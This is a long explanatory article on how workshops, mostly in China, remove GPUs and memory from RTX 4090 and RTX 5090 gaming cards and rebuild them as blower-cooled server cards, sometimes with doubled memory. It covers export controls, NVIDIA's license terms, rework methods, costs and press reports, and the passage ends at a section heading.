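# Harvesting and reworking AI chips from consumer graphics cards and retired servers

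## The parts of a graphics card and why its chip is worth removing

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a computer and carries its own processor, memory, power parts and cooling. The processor, or GPU (graphics processing unit), draws the frames of a video game and is equally good at the large matrix multiplications on which AI models run. Since at least 2023, workshops, most of the documented ones in China, have been taking gaming cards apart, removing the GPU and memory, and soldering them onto new boards shaped to fit AI servers. Some do the same with boards from retired data-center machines. An early account, Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, is based on photographs and on a factory visit by a user of the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. Much of the public evidence likewise comes from trade reporters working from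 other people's pictures, videos and shop listings.

The United States restricts exports of powerful chips to China, and the restriction covers gaming cards above a set level of computing performance. NVIDIA, the American company that designs these GPUs, lost the right to ship the RTX 4090's chip there on November 17, 2023, according to Club386's *This is what Chinese AI RTX 4090 looks like*. The newer RTX 5090 is barred too. Bringing the cards into China broke no Chinese law, as Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, remarked in a 2025 interview with Steve Burke, editor of the hardware review channel Gamers Nexus. Burke had filmed buyers, middlemen and a repair shop for a documentary on GPU smuggling. The shop was an ordinary business that fixed whatever cards came in, including export-controlled ones.

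### From the silicon outward

The die, at the center of the card, is the piece of silicon that holds the processor's circuits. The RTX 4090 uses a die called AD102, which NVIDIA says has an area of 608.5 square millimeters (equal to a square about 2.5 centimeters on a side) and 76.3 billion transistors. The die sits on a small carrier, and together they make up the package. A grid of solder balls on the underside joins the package to the board. TechPowerUp (2025), working from pictures of an RTX 5090 board at a trade show, described a very large package with the die in the middle and a metal brace to keep the carrier level. Workshops remove the whole package, with the die attached to its carrier throughout, although press reports usually say they remove the "die" or the "core".

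The memory chips sit around the package. Gaming cards use GDDR, graphics memory that comes in separate chips, each with its own solder joints. The RTX 5090 has sixteen 2 GB chips, each with a 32-bit connection, for a total of 32 GB and 512 bits. The AD102 has twelve 32-bit memory controllers. That number is fixed in the silicon, so a designer who wants more memory has to use higher-capacity chips or connect two to each controller.

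The card's power parts convert its 12-volt supply to the roughly one volt that the GPU core needs. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, so at that low voltage the current into the core reaches hundreds of amperes. According to Igor's Lab's *Teardown*, the Founders Edition, the version NVIDIA sells under its own name, has twenty converter stages for the core, each able to supply up to 70 amperes, and three more phases for the memory. A small separate chip holds the firmware, the software that starts the GPU and describes the card's memory and power settings. That chip and the label with the maker's serial number stay with the original board when the GPU package is moved to another, unless someone transfers them too.

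The circuit board holds the parts and also has to keep noise from the power supply out of the memory signals. The changes NVIDIA lists from the RTX 3090 include two extra board layers and a better insulating material, partly for this purpose. A replacement board also needs suitable layers and insulation to keep the noise out.

The cooler sits on top of the other parts and accounts for most of the card's weight. In the Founders Edition, it consists of a vapor chamber (a flat sealed vessel in which water boils over the hot die and condenses elsewhere), heat pipes, a stack of aluminum fins and two 116-millimeter fans. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Founders Edition Review The GPU* gives the whole card's dimensions as 304 by 137 by 61 millimeters.

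TSMC fabricates the silicon in Taiwan, but Chinese companies make the coolers and boards and source the capacitors and voltage regulators, Burke told ChinaTalk, and a card assembler draws on dozens of factories. A Chinese workshop can therefore get nearly everything it needs for a new card from nearby suppliers, but not the GPU.

### Memory beside the GPU and memory inside it

Most data-center accelerators, the processors built for AI servers, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor on the same carrier, inside the same package. NVIDIA's B200 combines two processor dies of about 800 square millimeters each with 192 GB of HBM, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's estimate of the module's production cost assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte of HBM, which puts the memory alone at roughly $2,700 to $3,300. If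 the package fails its factory test, the maker loses both the processor dies and the memory. The power parts and the board are added only after the package has passed.

Stripping an RTX 5090 yields one GPU package and sixteen separate memory chips, so a person can replace a bad memory chip or swap all sixteen for higher-capacity ones. On a B200-type module, the memory comes off with the GPU because both are in the same package. There is no practical way to enlarge that memory, and a dead memory stack probably makes the whole package unusable. Epoch was discussing factory yield, but a repair shop is hardly better equipped than the factory to take such a package apart.

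Some data-center cards use GDDR memory, as gaming cards do, instead of HBM. NVIDIA's L40 is one example, and it also uses the same die as the RTX 4090.

| | GeForce RTX 4090 | L40 |
|---|---|---|
| Die | AD102 | AD102 |
| Processor blocks in use, of 144 | 128 | 142 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (BF16), trillion operations per second | 165 | 181 |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 48 GB GDDR6 with error correction |
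| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 864 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 300 W |
| Cooling | Fans on the card, three slots (Founders Edition) | No fan, two slots |

By NVIDIA's figures, the L40 is less than 10 percent faster in this kind of arithmetic, and the gaming card reads its memory faster. But the L40 has twice the memory, in a slimmer card that draws less power. A generation earlier, NVIDIA also used one die in both the RTX 3090 Ti and the A40 data-center card. A die this large is expensive to design, and selling it in several products spreads the cost and lets NVIDIA use dies with a few faulty blocks. A gaming card can therefore contain nearly the same chip as a data-center card, on a board less suited to a data center. The L40 also shows that an AD102 can work with 48 GB, which makes a workshop's offer of an RTX 4090 with that amount more plausible.

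### Why the board is wrong for a server

Expansion cards plug into a computer in slots about 2 centimeters apart. The RTX 4090 Founders Edition takes up three slots, and some other makers' versions take up four, as Tom's Hardware noted. Eight slots can hold four two-slot cards but only two three-slot cards. A server reseller interviewed for CRN's *Gigabyte Axes GeForce RTX 3090 TURBO, Disrupting Partner Server Plans* in early 2021 said that NVIDIA's own three-slot RTX 3090 would not fit in most rack-mounted servers.

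Airflow is also a problem, because the large fans on a gaming card push much of the hot air into the case, where the next card draws it in again. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 Founders Edition does this even though it is only two slots thick. A blower card has a single fan that drives the air along the card and out through the back of the machine, so several can be installed side by side. It is louder and cools less well, but this matters less to the operator of a server room than to a gamer. The L40 has no fan and relies on those in the server.

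Buyers put up with all this because gaming cards were cheaper. Another reseller told CRN that NVIDIA's A100 data-center GPU was only about 20 percent faster than an older gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, at several times the cost. The comparison comes from one firm's test on an unnamed workload and doesn't account for the A100's larger memory, but it explains why universities and public laboratories were ordering gaming cards for their servers.

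### What NVIDIA allows

NVIDIA discourages this use, mainly through software. Under clause 2.8 of NVIDIA's February 2025 driver license, the user agrees that software for GeForce, the company's gaming brand, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". An older NVIDIA license contained the same ban, with an exception for blockchain processing, and stated that the terms covered the software and not the sale of the hardware. A user who breaks the terms loses the license and must destroy the software. The license is a private contract between the user and NVIDIA, separate from export law. The 2025 text also limits GeForce software to "GeForce or Titan hardware products you own". It does not define these products, so it is unclear whether a GeForce GPU on a workshop's board still counts as one.

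NVIDIA has tolerated small installations. A spokesperson told CRN that the company did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses "that do not operate at data center scale".

NVIDIA's dealings with card makers are harder to document. Gigabyte stopped selling its two-slot RTX 3090 blower card within months of announcing it and canceled resellers' back orders. PCWorld, following the site VideoCardz, listed five such models, from Emtek, Asus, Galax, Gigabyte and MSI, that had vanished from the makers' websites. MSI confirmed that its own were "removed for the moment", according to an update to TechRadar's *Some Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs could already be discontinued*. One reseller in CRN's report thought NVIDIA wanted to push everyone toward the A100, which is a plausible guess. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090 blower GPU sells for $5,999 at U.S. retailer* later stated only that NVIDIA "reportedly"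 discouraged these cards. The gap in the market is better documented than its cause. When that article appeared, no official partner had announced a blower RTX 5090, and the $5,999 card came from AFOX, which does not appear to be an official partner.

### What the rest of the card is worth

A workshop that rebuilds a thick card as a thin one has to throw away the original board and cooler, but these are cheap compared with the GPU and memory. Early in 2025 an unnamed card maker in China told a reviewer that the GPU and memory made up about 80 percent of the parts cost of an RTX 50-series card, and that a cooler with packaging cost between a few dozen dollars and a hundred. Sarfraz Khan reported this from a machine translation in *GPU Vendor Reveal The Reason For Higher NVIDIA RTX 50 Series Costs*. In *eBay Reseller Receives Returned GeForce RTX 5090 Without The GPU*, Khan later put the board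 and cooler at 10 to 20 percent, without giving a source. The two figures are consistent, but they come from one reporter, and neither comes from a published parts list.

The share has probably been falling. Memory makers have shifted toward HBM for AI data centers, and GDDR has become scarce. In May 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 cost 90 percent more than its launch price, according to PC Gamer's *If this breakdown of the full cost*. According to the overclocker der8auer, as reported by Notebookcheck, NVIDIA often sells card makers the GPU and memory as a bundle, so higher memory prices directly raise what they pay. The trend is similar for data-center chips. Epoch AI estimated that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of component spending between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while boards, power components and similar parts fell from 15 to 9 percent.

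Khan gives up to $900 as the production cost of an RTX 5080, so a board and cooler at 10 to 20 percent of that would be worth $90 to $180. A workshop that removes the chip recovers little of this value; in 2023 the leftover parts sometimes sold for under $50. The workshop must also buy a new board and cooler, pay for labor and bear the loss of any GPUs it ruins. Tom's Hardware pointed out that removal takes special equipment, close temperature control and expert soldering, and carries a high risk of damage. The donor card is by far the largest expense, since the workshop pays the full retail markup on it. A conversion makes sense only if server operators will pay enough extra for a thin version that fits to cover the other costs.

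A thief doesn't have to buy the card that the chips come from. The eBay reseller in Khan's report sold a working RTX 5090 for $4,000 and got it back with the GPU and all the memory missing from under the cooler.

### Four kinds of work

Reports on this trade tend to run together four activities that have different effects on the card and on any record of it.

Repair leaves the GPU on its original board. Burke told ChinaTalk that the part that fails is usually a transistor or capacitor costing about three cents, and that the silicon itself is very durable. Replacing the failed part keeps China's stock of GPUs from shrinking but doesn't add to it.

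Moving the chip means taking the package, generally with its memory, off one board and soldering it to another. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* describes this being done to RTX 5090 cards on a large scale. The GPU calculates as before, but on a board that its original maker didn't build.

Adding memory lets the card hold a larger model but does not change the GPU's arithmetic speed. The repair shop in Burke's documentary also offered this upgrade to customers with AI work. A technician may add the memory on the original board or while moving the GPU to a new one.

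Relabeling changes only the sticker, the box or the paperwork. Tom's Hardware reported on photographs, apparently from a facility in China, that showed blower cards labeled "RTX5090 32G D7 Turbo". Some of the boxes bore the names of RTX 4090 and RTX 4070 blower cards, so an inspector who relied on them would have recorded the wrong model. ITC.ua presumed the names were meant to hide the contents. The photographs don't show who built the cards or whether their GPUs came from other boards.

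## How a gaming card is rebuilt as a server card

A conversion line turns an RTX 5090 gaming card into a two-slot blower card with a new board and cooler. Of the original main parts, the line needs to reuse only the GPU package and the sixteen memory chips around it. In July 2025, Khan described a video of one such line, in which the company tests each card, removes the GPU and memory, solders them to a custom board, adds a blower cooler, tests the finished card and packs it.

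Electronics technicians call the middle part of this process "rework". They melt the solder joints under a component, lift it off and mount it again. Repair shops do the same with phones and laptops. Reworking a large GPU is harder because it has more than a thousand joints hidden beneath it, and riskier because a single failure can cost the workshop thousands of dollars.

### Testing the donor card

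The workshop runs each donor card before taking it apart to check that the GPU worked when it was bought. If a working GPU then fails on its new board, either the rework damaged something or the new board is faulty.

The test also protects the workshop against fraud. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, described a card with a piece of plastic in place of the GPU. The fake was marked with a production date of 2030, and the memory didn't work either. Because the cooler covers these parts, a buyer can't detect the fraud without powering up the card or removing the cooler.

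A card that fails the test may still be a good donor if the fault is in the board, which the workshop will discard anyway. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the written version of Burke's documentary, describes independent Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of export-controlled cards.

The hard part is finding out which component failed. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* describes how Tony, who runs the repair business Northwest Repairs, diagnosed one card. Its lights came on and its fans spun, but it produced no picture. A diagnostic program pointed to one memory chip. Tony resoldered the chip and the card started, but then it failed in a different way. The main fault was a crack in the board, which had cut a connection buried between its layers. Tony ran three wires around the damage, and the card passed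 a full round of stress tests. The GPU had been sound, so a conversion workshop could have moved it to a new board instead of adding the wires.

Workers next remove the cooler, exposing the board and the top of the die. These gaming cards have no metal lid over the die, so a worker who pries the cooler off at an angle can chip the die's edge and ruin the GPU before any soldering starts.

### Heating and lifting the chips

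Most electronics makers now use a lead-free solder of tin with about 3 percent silver and 0.5 percent copper, which melts between 217 and 220 degrees Celsius. The older tin-lead solder, which some repairers still prefer because it needs less heat, melts at 183 degrees. To remove a GPU, a technician has to melt every joint under it at the same moment, which is difficult because the copper layers in the board carry heat away. Technicians usually warm the whole board from below and then heat the GPU from above until even the coolest joint is some way past the melting point. They then lift the GPU with a suction tool. The memory chips have a couple of hundred joints each and come off more easily.

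Lifting the GPU package before every solder ball has melted can tear off the copper pads to which the balls attach. Only adhesion holds each pad to the resin beneath it, and the resin softens well below the temperature at which solder melts. Torn pads on the old board don't matter if the workshop is finished with it, but a torn pad on the underside of the package may stop the GPU from working properly. Many of the package's pads share the job of carrying power or ground, and the GPU may run without one of these, but it won't run properly if it loses a pad that carries a memory signal.

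Heat also bends the package. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and the carrier beneath it by about 15. For a die 25 millimeters across, like the one in the RTX 4090, a rise of 220 degrees lengthens the silicon by about 0.02 millimeter and the carrier by about 0.08. The two can't slide past each other, so the package bows, and the bow changes with temperature. A bow of a tenth of a millimeter is a lot when the solder balls are around half a millimeter high. While the solder is liquid, some balls can lose contact and others can squash together and short out.

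The resin in a package slowly absorbs moisture from the air. At 240 degrees, trapped water produces steam at about 33 times atmospheric pressure, enough to split the layers of the package apart. Engineers call this popcorning, after the noise. Factories prevent it by keeping parts in sealed bags and limiting their time outside. At one common sensitivity rating the limit is 168 hours, after which the factory has to dry the part in a low-temperature oven before soldering it. A donor card has usually been out of the bag for months. Its GPU may have dried out if the card was running hot, but not if it was sitting on a warehouse shelf. Khan's account of the 2025 line doesn't mention a drying step, though the video may have left it out because it isn't interesting to watch.

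### New solder balls

The lifted package has uneven solder left on its underside. A technician melts and wipes this away, taking care not to scrape the pads, and then applies new solder balls through a stencil, a thin metal sheet with one hole for each pad, and heats them to fix them in place. The memory chips also need this process, called reballing, unless the workshop fits new ones.

Tom's Hardware calls the job expert work in which the slightest mistake can destroy the chip or the board. But Gamers Nexus recalls that a repairer Burke's team met in the Chinese interior thinks taking off a GPU and reballing it "is no big deal". Both are probably right, because the work is risky but someone who does it every day with the right stencil gets good at it.

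Practice can't reduce the number of times the package has to be heated. The card's original maker heated it once to solder it to the first board. The workshop heats it again to remove it, again to attach new solder balls and again to mount it. The package therefore passes the melting point of solder four times, not counting cleaning. Under J-STD-020, the industry's standard for classifying moisture-sensitive parts, a package maker exposes samples to humid air, sends them through a soldering oven three times and then checks them for damage. A converted GPU has been heated more times than that test covers. It won't necessarily fail, because the standard sets a minimum and many parts survive more. If the first attempt at mounting goes wrong, taking the GPU off and trying again adds three more heatings.

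The damage builds up in two places. At each joint, tin in the solder reacts with the copper pad to form a brittle layer, which thickens each time the solder melts. Inside the package, much smaller solder bumps, surrounded by hardened epoxy, connect the die to its carrier. These bumps get nearly as hot as the solder balls outside. A technician can replace the balls but can't reach the bumps, so a cracked bump ruins the GPU.

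Tony's repair also shows that heat from one job can damage earlier work. After reballing the GPU, he found a short circuit in the memory and traced it to the chip he had reballed earlier. Tom's Hardware said thermal expansion was the likely cause, and that the repeated heating had probably widened the crack in the board. A conversion line starts with a fresh board, so there is no existing crack to widen, and it can reduce the risk to earlier solder work by soldering the GPU and memory together in one pass.

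### The new board

The replacement board is complex because it has to do everything the old one did in a shape that suits a server. AleksandarK counted more than 40 capacitors in a leaked picture of a card maker's RTX 5090 board (*NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 PCB Pictured, Massive GPU Die*, TechPowerUp). The board was reportedly based on NVIDIA's PG145 reference design. Card makers commonly start with such a design and alter it, so many companies besides NVIDIA know how to wire up the GPU.

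The best evidence of where workshops get their designs is for the RTX 4090. UNIKO's Hardware (2025), a Chinese-language hardware site, compared teardown videos of converted cards with doubled memory. It found about three layouts of the power parts, two of them nearly alike. These formed two families, which matched the two layouts in blower versions of the RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090 D, a slower model for the Chinese market. The site concluded that someone had started from those blower boards, borrowed ideas for the memory from NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, and then developed a separate design.

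This inference is drawn from pictures, but it is reasonable. Any board for the same GPU has to put the memory in much the same places, so a resemblance there would mean little. UNIKO's Hardware compared the power parts, where a designer has more freedom. It also noticed that the number of power parts changed between earlier and later videos, which suggests the board went through several rounds of development. The converted cards had a power target of 450 watts, compared with 300 for the workstation card, which would explain why nobody could copy the workstation board unchanged.

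The RTX 5090 boards in the 2025 video have the power connector at the end of the card. Gaming cards usually have it on the long upper edge, where the plug sticks up toward the lid of the server. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* gives simpler cable routing and a lower risk of overheating as the reasons for the change.

### Soldering and cooling

At this point the work resembles making a new card. In an ordinary factory, one machine prints solder paste on the bare board and another places the components in the paste. The board then passes through a reflow oven, which warms it gradually, holds it above the solder's melting point for a minute or so and cools it at a controlled rate. Some factories fill the oven with nitrogen to keep oxygen away from the hot metal. The surface tension of the liquid solder corrects small placement errors by pulling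 each package into line with its pads.

According to TechRadar, the 2025 line used robotic arms to remove the GPUs, pick-and-place machines to set them on the new boards and automated equipment to solder them. Cameras then checked alignment and build quality, but cameras can't see the joints in the middle of the grid of solder balls under the package, where a ball may have touched the paste without merging with it. Factories find those faults with X-rays or by running the card, and TechRadar doesn't mention X-rays.

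The cooler is fitted last. A blower has to remove several hundred watts of heat from a card two slots thick, so its base must sit flat on the GPU and reach every memory chip. New solder balls can leave a package slightly higher or lower than before, and soft thermal pads over the memory make up the difference. Contact can be poor even on a big manufacturer's card. When Tony opened the broken RTX 5090, made by PNY, he found that the plate meant to cool the memory wasn't properly touching the cooler.

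### The final test and the life of the card

A workshop runs the finished card under load before shipping it, a burn-in meant to bring out early failures. A half-formed solder joint may work on a cold card but open when the card heats up and the parts expand. If it opens in the workshop, a technician can redo it, though this exposes the card to more heat.

Burn-in is a poor guide to how long a good card will last. Solder joints wear out mostly because repeated warming and cooling flexes them until they crack. By a common engineering rule of thumb, halving the temperature swing makes a joint last about four times as long. Server use may reduce this wear, because a gaming card heats and cools with every session, while a busy server card can stay near one temperature for weeks. However, a rack of blower cards runs hot, and steady heat ages cards in other ways.

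These sources don't give a failure rate for converted cards. Khan and TechRadar don't report how many GPUs the 2025 line ruined or how many finished cards were returned, and Tony's repair is a single case with a badly damaged board. Prices give a rough limit on how many cards a workshop can ruin. If it pays $4,000 for a card and sells the converted version for $4,400, it loses money once it ruins more than one card in eleven, even if boards, coolers and labor are free. The real limit may be higher, because the premium may be larger and the workshop can sell the memory from ruined cards. Still, the trade has lasted for three years, which would be very unlikely if experienced workers often destroyed the GPU.

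### The 2023 conversions

The earliest well-documented case is a factory that a Baidu Tieba user visited in late 2023. The visitor reported seeing workers dismantle RTX 4090 cards and solder the GPU and memory onto what the account called a "special reference" board with a blower cooler. Photographs that circulated with the story showed pallets of Gainward and Palit cards, and later pictures also showed cards from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. The evidence for the soldering is the visitor's account, since the pallets show only that someone had a large stock of gaming cards.

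Tom's Hardware wrote that the factory had reportedly received its stock before the US ban took effect, and that NVIDIA had reportedly rushed as many cards as it could to Chinese customers by then. AleksandarK, in *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards*, also wrote that NVIDIA had reportedly moved a substantial inventory in anticipation of the ban. If so, these cards entered China legally, and the factory was changing their shape rather than smuggling them. Manli, MSI and AFOX had already made blower versions of the RTX 4090, but these had become almost impossible to buy in China. Tom's Hardware called the factory one of many starting to appear but didn't describe any others.

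Workshops treated the older RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti the same way. These are much slower than an RTX 4090 but have the same 24 GB of memory, and memory often determines whether a language model will fit on a card. Cards that already had a blower cooler went into servers unchanged, and only the thick versions needed rebuilding. By then, the price of an RTX 3090 in China had risen 40 percent, to $986.

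### The 2025 video

The RTX 5090 line became public in July 2025 through a video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The English-language coverage was secondhand, with Khan crediting UNIKO's Hardware and TechRadar crediting the site Guru3D. Neither named the person who filmed the video or the company that owned the line.

Both describe a largely automated plant, and TechRadar mentions shelves of full-power RTX 5090 cards waiting for conversion. If their descriptions are accurate, the video is good evidence that at least one Chinese company had turned the rework into a factory process. The number of cards converted is much less certain. Khan guessed from the look of the place that the company had "probably transformed thousands", and TechRadar put "thousands" in its headline but gave no count in the article.

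The two also go beyond the video in explaining how the cards reached China. Khan says they were smuggled, and TechRadar says the company was bypassing export restrictions. The full RTX 5090 was barred from export to China, so someone probably broke US rules, but footage of a soldering line can't show who broke them or where. TechRadar is not entirely reliable on the background. It says NVIDIA had not officially released the RTX 5090 D, the version for China with reduced AI performance, but that card had been on sale for months and Khan was already writing about its replacement.

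### The footage of October 2026

On October 23, 2026, the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC posted footage from inside a conversion workshop and said several clips had leaked on the social network X. Tangermann (2026), in *Leaked Video Shows China Taking Apart Thousands of RTX 5090s*, credits his still images to an X user called diandian4423. It is unclear where they were filmed, or whether that user filmed them or passed them on.

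The most careful account is Kicevski's *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* (2026). Kicevski writes that the footage shows workers removing three-fan coolers and then separating the GPUs and memory from the boards. According to HKEPC's description, which he relies on for the later steps, workers move the parts to a different board and add a two-slot blower cooler with a copper base. They then run graphics loads and stability checks on open test rigs before repacking the cards for delivery.

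*Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026), a Polish report from Spider's Web, describes dozens of Asus, Gigabyte and PNY cards on the benches, including expensive ROG Astral models, along with NVIDIA's own Founders Edition. The Founders Edition is already two slots thick, so rebuilding it improves airflow but saves no space. A workshop may also prefer to sell one uniform product, regardless of which donor cards it can get.

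People do more of the visible work here than in the 2025 video, but the operation isn't necessarily cruder. Each brand's cooler has its own screws and clips, which suits manual work, while the packages underneath are all alike and suit a machine. The two videos may also focus on different parts of similar production lines.

Press reports again disagreed about the number of cards. Tangermann's headline gives "thousands" and Spider's Web gives "hundreds", while Kicevski says the footage doesn't establish a total. The highest figure, thousands of conversions a day, comes from Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a short summary of a Tom's Hardware article, which notes that the estimate rests on leaked footage. Several outlets linked the workshops to the shortage of RTX 5090 cards in shops, but Kicevski points out that the footage can't show how much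 the workshops contribute to it. The footage also doesn't show who buys the finished cards, which Tangermann calls "unclear at best".

### Why the work is done in China

No workshop in these accounts gives a price for labor, so the reasons for its low cost are partly inferred. The most obvious reason is that China already has the board makers and parts suppliers that Burke described to ChinaTalk. A card factory already has the printers, placement machines, ovens and test benches that a conversion line needs, so it can take on conversions by adding a way to remove the old chips. A company elsewhere would have to buy the equipment or send its boards out for assembly.

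Designing a board also costs the same whether the workshop builds ten or ten thousand. If the design and its trial versions cost $50,000, they would add $5,000 to the cost of each card in a run of ten but only $10 in a run of 5,000. Nearby suppliers shorten the trials. UNIKO's Hardware saw changes from one RTX 4090 board to the next, the kind a designer makes after building a few, watching them fail and ordering more. Chinese repair shops provide workers who already know how to remove and reball a GPU, and who can repair some of the cards that fail the final test.

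The GPU can be removed outside China, because the job takes only one skilled person and a heating station. Gamers Nexus spoke with a Chinese national living in the United States who bought graphics cards there, stripped them and shipped only the GPUs to companies in China, in violation of US export law. Reusing a GPU requires the new board, and the companies that make those boards are in China.

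## Adding memory, and what the rebuilt card can do for AI work

A workshop that is putting an RTX 4090's GPU on a new board can design the board to hold twice as much memory. Buyers want this because an AI model runs well only if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit on the card. The extra memory doesn't change the card's rating under US export rules, because the formula for the rating doesn't include memory.

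### Two chips on each memory channel

The standard RTX 4090 board has twelve 2 GB memory chips, each with its own memory controller, for a total of 24 GB. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* points out that denser chips of the type this GPU uses, GDDR6X, are not readily available, so workshops add more 2 GB chips instead of fitting bigger ones, which would be the simplest upgrade. They use a clamshell layout, in which two chips on opposite sides of the board share one controller and each uses 16 of its 32 data lines. The card then has 24 chips and 48 GB of memory.

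Doubling the memory leaves bandwidth unchanged, because the number of data lines is the same. Each of the 384 lines carries 21 billion bits a second, so the GPU can read 384 × 21 ÷ 8 = 1,008 GB a second with either layout. Reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds on a standard card and 48 on a converted one. This read time limits the speed of a language model that fills the card.

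NVIDIA uses clamshell layouts too. The RTX 3090 has twelve 1 GB memory chips on each side of the board, so a technician can in principle bring it to 48 GB by replacing them with 2 GB chips. The RTX 4090's standard board has memory positions on one side only, so its upgrade needs a new board.

Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* summarizes the fullest description of a finished card, a video by the Russian YouTube channel My Computer. The channel traced the cooler's design to Peladin, a Chinese maker of mini-PCs and graphics cards. The memory chips looked new and had matching dates, but the GPU may have come from a used card. Thermal pads and a backplate cooled the twelve memory chips on the rear. In a half-hour graphics test, the GPU settled at 70 degrees Celsius and the memory at 86, while the fan ran at over 5,000 revolutions a minute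 and produced 65 decibels. A shop that sells these cards supplied this one, so it may have been better than average.

Tom's Hardware thought the board looked like an RTX 30-series design and suggested it was based on a modified RTX 3090 board. UNIKO's Hardware traced the power parts to blower versions of the RTX 4090. A designer could have borrowed from both designs, but the memory layout is weaker evidence than the power parts.

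The card also needs firmware that matches the new memory. With that firmware, Windows recognized the card, and it ran on NVIDIA's ordinary GeForce drivers.

Both small shops and factories can do this work. For the Gamers Nexus documentary, Burke's team filmed a 48 GB card being built at the repair shop.

### What the upgrade costs

Tom's Hardware priced another build, by VIK-on, a Russian PC technician who used an MSI RTX 4090 as the donor. A kit with the clamshell board, most of its small parts and a blower cooler sold for about $142 in China, and twelve more memory chips at $24 each brought the total to $430. With an RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,599, the full cost was $2,029, while finished 48 GB cards sold for about $3,320 in China. VIK-on spent less by taking the extra memory from broken cards.

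These prices appear to be from 2025, some months after the RTX 5090 came out, and $1,599 was already a low estimate for an RTX 4090. Late that year, Hardware Corner's ranking of GPUs for language models listed a standard RTX 4090 at $2,574 and the 48 GB version at $3,100. A workshop that bought and sold at those prices would spend $3,004 on parts and have $96 left to cover labor and ruined GPUs. Workshops presumably paid less for their donor cards by buying in bulk or taking used and faulty ones.

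By 2026, upgrading a card bought at retail was no longer profitable. A price tracker in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's purported GeForce RTX 5090 Ti GPU* showed one standard RTX 4090 on sale for $3,840 in May. With the $430 upgrade, it would cost $4,270, which is $950 more than the finished card had sold for. To break even at the old selling price, a workshop would have to buy donor cards for $2,890 or less.

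The price of the memory has probably risen as well. In the same month, TweakTown reported that NVIDIA was about to charge card makers $300 more for the RTX 5090 because of the cost of its GDDR7 memory. Spread over sixteen chips, that is nearly $19 a chip. GDDR6X is a different product, but a similar rise would add about $225 to the upgrade. Converted cards may well sell for more now too, in which case the trade could be as profitable as before, but the 2025 example doesn't show its current margins.

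### Tested cards and advertised cards

Independent testers have run the 48 GB RTX 4090 and published their measurements. The evidence for the other versions is thinner.

Campbell, in *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, reported that large Chinese cloud companies were using high volumes of modified RTX 4090 D cards with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super cards with 32 GB. Both capacities fit two 2 GB chips per memory controller, since the RTX 4090 D has twelve controllers, like the RTX 4090, and the RTX 4080 Super has eight. But Campbell had no pictures of the cards and didn't know how anyone had made them. Deltia's Gaming's *RTX 4090 48GB VRAM Modded GPU In China Tested; Check Results* (2025) partly supports the report by naming the RTX 4090 D as one of the donors for 48 GB cards.

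An RTX 4090 with 96 GB is much less plausible. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 with upgraded 96GB VRAM teased* said the card was not in mass production. A 96 GB card would need 24 chips of 4 GB each, twice the capacity of the GDDR6X chips that workshops can buy.

The RTX 5090 is a better candidate for 96 GB because its GDDR7 memory also comes in 3 GB chips. Its GPU has sixteen memory controllers, so one 3 GB chip on each gives 48 GB and two give 96 GB. NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 workstation card uses the same GB202 die with 96 GB, which shows that the die supports that much memory.

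The first listing appeared in September 2026, when Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology, a Chinese contract manufacturer, offered a 96 GB RTX 5090 on Alibaba for $3,888. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*, this was 35 percent below the US price of a standard RTX 5090, which implies a US price of about $6,000. Dexter (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае*, put the price of an RTX Pro 6000 at $16,000 to $18,000 and presumed that the modified card had 32 memory chips of 3 GB each.

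The Alibaba price is hard to believe. It is about $2,000 less than the donor card costs in the United States, and the nearest equivalent product sells for four times the Alibaba price. The seller may have chosen the figure to attract inquiries, or it may not include the GPU, which Dexter notes a builder can buy separately. Gerke also said in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* that the price and specifications raised questions.

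A second listing, in November 2026, looks more serious in some ways. TecStudio's *RTX 5090 modificada aparece à venda com 96 GB de memória* (2026) describes an offer on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods, by a seller in Changsha who deals only with companies. The price shown, 6,488,888 yuan or about $900,000, is a placeholder. Buyers must sign a confidentiality agreement and can have the hardware tested only through verified intermediaries. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports that VIK-on, who drew attention to the listing, thinks the card is based on the Max-Q version of the RTX Pro 6000.

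The listing includes a photograph of a board with Samsung memory on both sides. HardverFokusz.hu reports sixteen 3 GB chips, which would total only 48 GB, but it may have counted only one side. It also gives the GPU's marking as GB202-300-A1, the version of the die that NVIDIA puts in the RTX 5090. If the marking is genuine, the board isn't just a relabelled workstation card. The photograph can't show whether the memory works, and nobody has published a test of a working 96 GB RTX 5090.

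### Which models fit

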